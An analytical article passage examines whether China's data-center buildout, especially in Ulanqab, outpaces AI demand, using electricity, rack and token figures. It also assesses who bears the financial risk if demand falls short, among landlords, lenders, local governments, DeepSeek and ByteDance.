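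Electricity use offers a rough check on how empty the data centers are. China's data centers used 170 billion kWh in 2025, an average of 19.4 GW. At a PUE of 1.36, about 14 GW of that reached the computing equipment, or roughly 60% of the 24 GW if that figure is IT power. BloombergNEF's forecast, reported by The Star, implies lower current use of about 131 billion kWh, which would be 46% of the 24 GW. Even a busy data center typically uses 60–80% of its capacity, so a good part of China's capacity may be empty, but almost certainly not 80%. However, electricity use doesn't show whether the servers are doing anything useful.

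*China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that advanced computing is scarce, while older and weaker chips sit unused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November that places with cheap power lack customers, who are instead in places short of power, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

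Local politics makes the surplus worse. Superiors judge local officials on investment, racks and petaflops, 刘 writes, whereas companies care about how many hours of each chip's time they can sell. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 mention AI in their current five-year plans. Chen (2026) writes in *Backlash vs boom* that even towns and counties now compete for data centers, and that some have won investment away from major cities. President Xi Jinping has asked officials whether every province really needs to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

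### Ulanqab as a test

The skeptics' examples are mostly small projects without a big customer, so Ulanqab, which has big customers, is a better guide to the risk DeepSeek and ByteDance are taking.

| Measure | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Average load, computing equipment only | First half of 2026 | About 0.77 GW |
| Average load, whole sites | First half of 2026 | 0.92 GW |
| 460,000 racks in operation | October 2026 | About 1.15 GW |
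| 720,000 racks built | October 2026 | About 1.8 GW |
| Running and planned (Goldman Sachs) | June 2026 | 12.5 GW |
| Signed IT load (local government) | Mid-October 2026 | Over 25 GW |

The average loads come from the 4 billion kWh that the city's data centers used in the first half of the year, and the rack figures again assume 2.5 kW each. Capacity figures for this one city can differ more than thirtyfold depending on what is counted, so a fifteenfold difference for the whole country isn't surprising.

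The racks in operation seem to be in real use. Their computing load was about two-thirds of capacity, which is normal for a working data center. More racks have probably come into operation since the half-year ended.

Demand may also have kept up with construction so far. Goldman Sachs estimated that customers used about 0.8 of the 1.2 GW available in 2025, or 66%, according to 虎嗅网. In October 2026, 64% of racks were in operation. If the two measures are comparable, the city's capacity grew by about half while the share in use stayed nearly the same. However, Goldman Sachs may have counted only capacity already in operation, in which case they are not comparable.

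Builders are acting as if they have plenty of customers. The chief technology officer of Envision's AI data center business told the Chinese outlet LatePost that customers who used to accept a year of construction now sometimes ask for a finished hall in two or three months, according to 格隆汇's *乌兰察布AI基建有多疯狂* (2026). One project manager said the builder would owe 500,000 yuan in compensation for each day a hall was late. These terms suggest that customers have chips to install.

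The 25 GW of commitments is 32 times the average computing load, but the 24 GW gap between them is a very poor measure of how much space is vacant now. Most of the committed capacity doesn't exist yet, and developers can cancel or delay a project at little cost before construction starts. New halls also take about a year to fill.

If Ulanqab's load kept rising by 85% a year, its recent pace, it would take about four and a half years to reach 12.5 GW and nearly six to reach 25 GW. In the last year before reaching 25 GW, Ulanqab would have to add more than 11 GW, almost half of what SemiAnalysis counts in all of China today.

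Under BloombergNEF's forecast, demand in 2030 would be too low to fill Ulanqab's 25 GW of signed capacity. At a typical 70% load and a PUE of 1.2, that capacity would use about 184 billion kWh a year. BloombergNEF expects data centers across China to use 329 billion kWh in 2030, with about a third of the capacity in the north and northwest. If electricity use is divided the same way, that region would use roughly 110 billion kWh. Even if Ulanqab served all of that demand, about two-fifths of its signed capacity would have no users in 2030.

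Servers are an even bigger obstacle. Investment in the signed projects totals over 500 billion yuan, according to 华商韬略's *什么是乌兰察布？* (2026), or over 700 billion, according to Zhang. That is 20–28 billion yuan per gigawatt, enough for the buildings but not for the equipment inside them. At the brokers' prices, servers for 25 GW would cost about 3.6 trillion yuan. ByteDance would need nearly eight years to buy them, even if it spent $70 billion a year on servers alone.

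Some of the commitments may also depend on the same tenant. Science and Technology Daily's *内蒙古乌兰察布：绿色算力成为核心竞争力* (2026) reported that VNET, ChinData and other landlords signed up in August to build more than 5 GW in Ulanqab's Jining district. A month later, ByteDance was reported to be discussing 5 to 6 GW with data center providers in the city. ByteDance is reportedly a customer of both VNET and ChinData, so the two figures may well refer to the same buildings. If ByteDance changed its mind, several landlords would lose their main customer at once.

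### Signs of demand

Chinese people and companies are using AI much more than they did two years ago. The country's models processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion in March 2026, according to government figures in Economic Information Daily's *内蒙古乌兰察布：向“Token之都”迈进* (2026). By mid-2026, more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI, according to 华商韬略. SemiAnalysis reported in September that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 345 million monthly users, and 投中网 reported that DeepSeek had 129 million.

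The number of users can't grow much longer at this rate, because over half the population already uses AI. Further growth has to come mainly from heavier use, such as AI agents that work for hours or models that generate video. Such growth is plausible, and the 40% rise in tokens in the first few months of 2026 is consistent with it. Xie Rendong, a manager at Tencent Financial Cloud, told the November conference that demand for computing was growing three times as fast as supply. But Tencent sells computing, and Yicai Global didn't report how Xie measured demand or supply.

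Token counts are also an imperfect measure of the need for data centers, because companies keep finding ways to produce each token with less computing. Lower prices then attract more use, but nobody knows whether use will always grow enough to offset the savings in computing.

Users also may not pay enough to cover the cost. At its 2026 pace, DeepSeek's revenue is about 0.8 billion yuan a year. At the rates VNET's wholesale customers pay, a 1 GW site would cost DeepSeek 6.2 billion yuan a year, nearly eight times its revenue, excluding chips. Even if users filled the site, DeepSeek could still need investors' money to keep it open.

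### Who loses if demand disappoints

In a rented data center, the landlord bears the loss once the lease ends, or sooner if the tenant defaults or has enough bargaining power to renegotiate. ByteDance, which occupies about a fifth of China's capacity, could probably get better terms from a landlord that hoped for its next order. This is the landlords' weak bargaining position that the investor described. If landlords built 5 to 6 GW for ByteDance at GDS's cost per gigawatt, it would cost them 100–120 billion yuan, more than twice GDS's total debt.

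Lenders are the next group at risk, because GDS typically borrows about 60% of a project's cost. They are fairly safe while a large company is paying rent. If it leaves, their collateral is an empty building, and other landlords in the city may have empty buildings too. Goldman Sachs warned that so much new capacity in Ulanqab could push down rack rents. Builders and equipment suppliers are also at risk, because GDS will still owe them about 3.5 billion yuan for work done in 2026.

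If demand falls short, the risk to local governments depends partly on who paid for the data centers. Private companies are paying for most of Ulanqab's, so the city wouldn't have to repay their loans. But it would lose taxes and jobs, and the investment deals signed there are worth more than four times its yearly economic output. Poorer places that paid for data centers themselves are in more danger. Guizhou, in the southwest, has high debts and hasn't made a profit on its data centers despite large subsidies, according to The Strategist. Small businesses would suffer too. One village near Ulanqab's data centers had 4 restaurants before 2023 and now has 35.

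If demand fell short, an AI company that buys its own servers would lose the most on them, because they cost about seven times as much as the building. It could move or sell the servers, but chips lose value quickly, and in a slump other companies would be selling too.

An AI company that builds its own data centers takes on the risk that they sit partly empty. If DeepSeek built 1 GW and needed only half of it, about 10 billion yuan of its money would be tied up in empty halls. That is around 6% of what it has reportedly raised, so it would hurt but probably not ruin the company. DeepSeek's outside investors would share the loss, although most of them have no vote on whether to build.

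An owner also can't benefit when rents fall. At a 6% cost of capital over 15 years, owning costs about as much as renting now. If a glut in Ulanqab cut the rent in the 10 MW example by a fifth, a company with its own 1 GW building would pay about 520 million yuan a year more than a competitor that signed a new lease.

ByteDance can bear the risk of unused space more easily than DeepSeek. It owns only a few percent of the capacity it uses, and it could use a hall it didn't need for AI to run its video apps, or rent the hall out through its cloud business. It could also let a lease expire elsewhere and move that work into its own building, which would leave the landlord with the empty hall. DeepSeek has no large business besides its models, so it would have to find an outside customer for its spare space, probably when other landlords in Ulanqab were also looking for customers.
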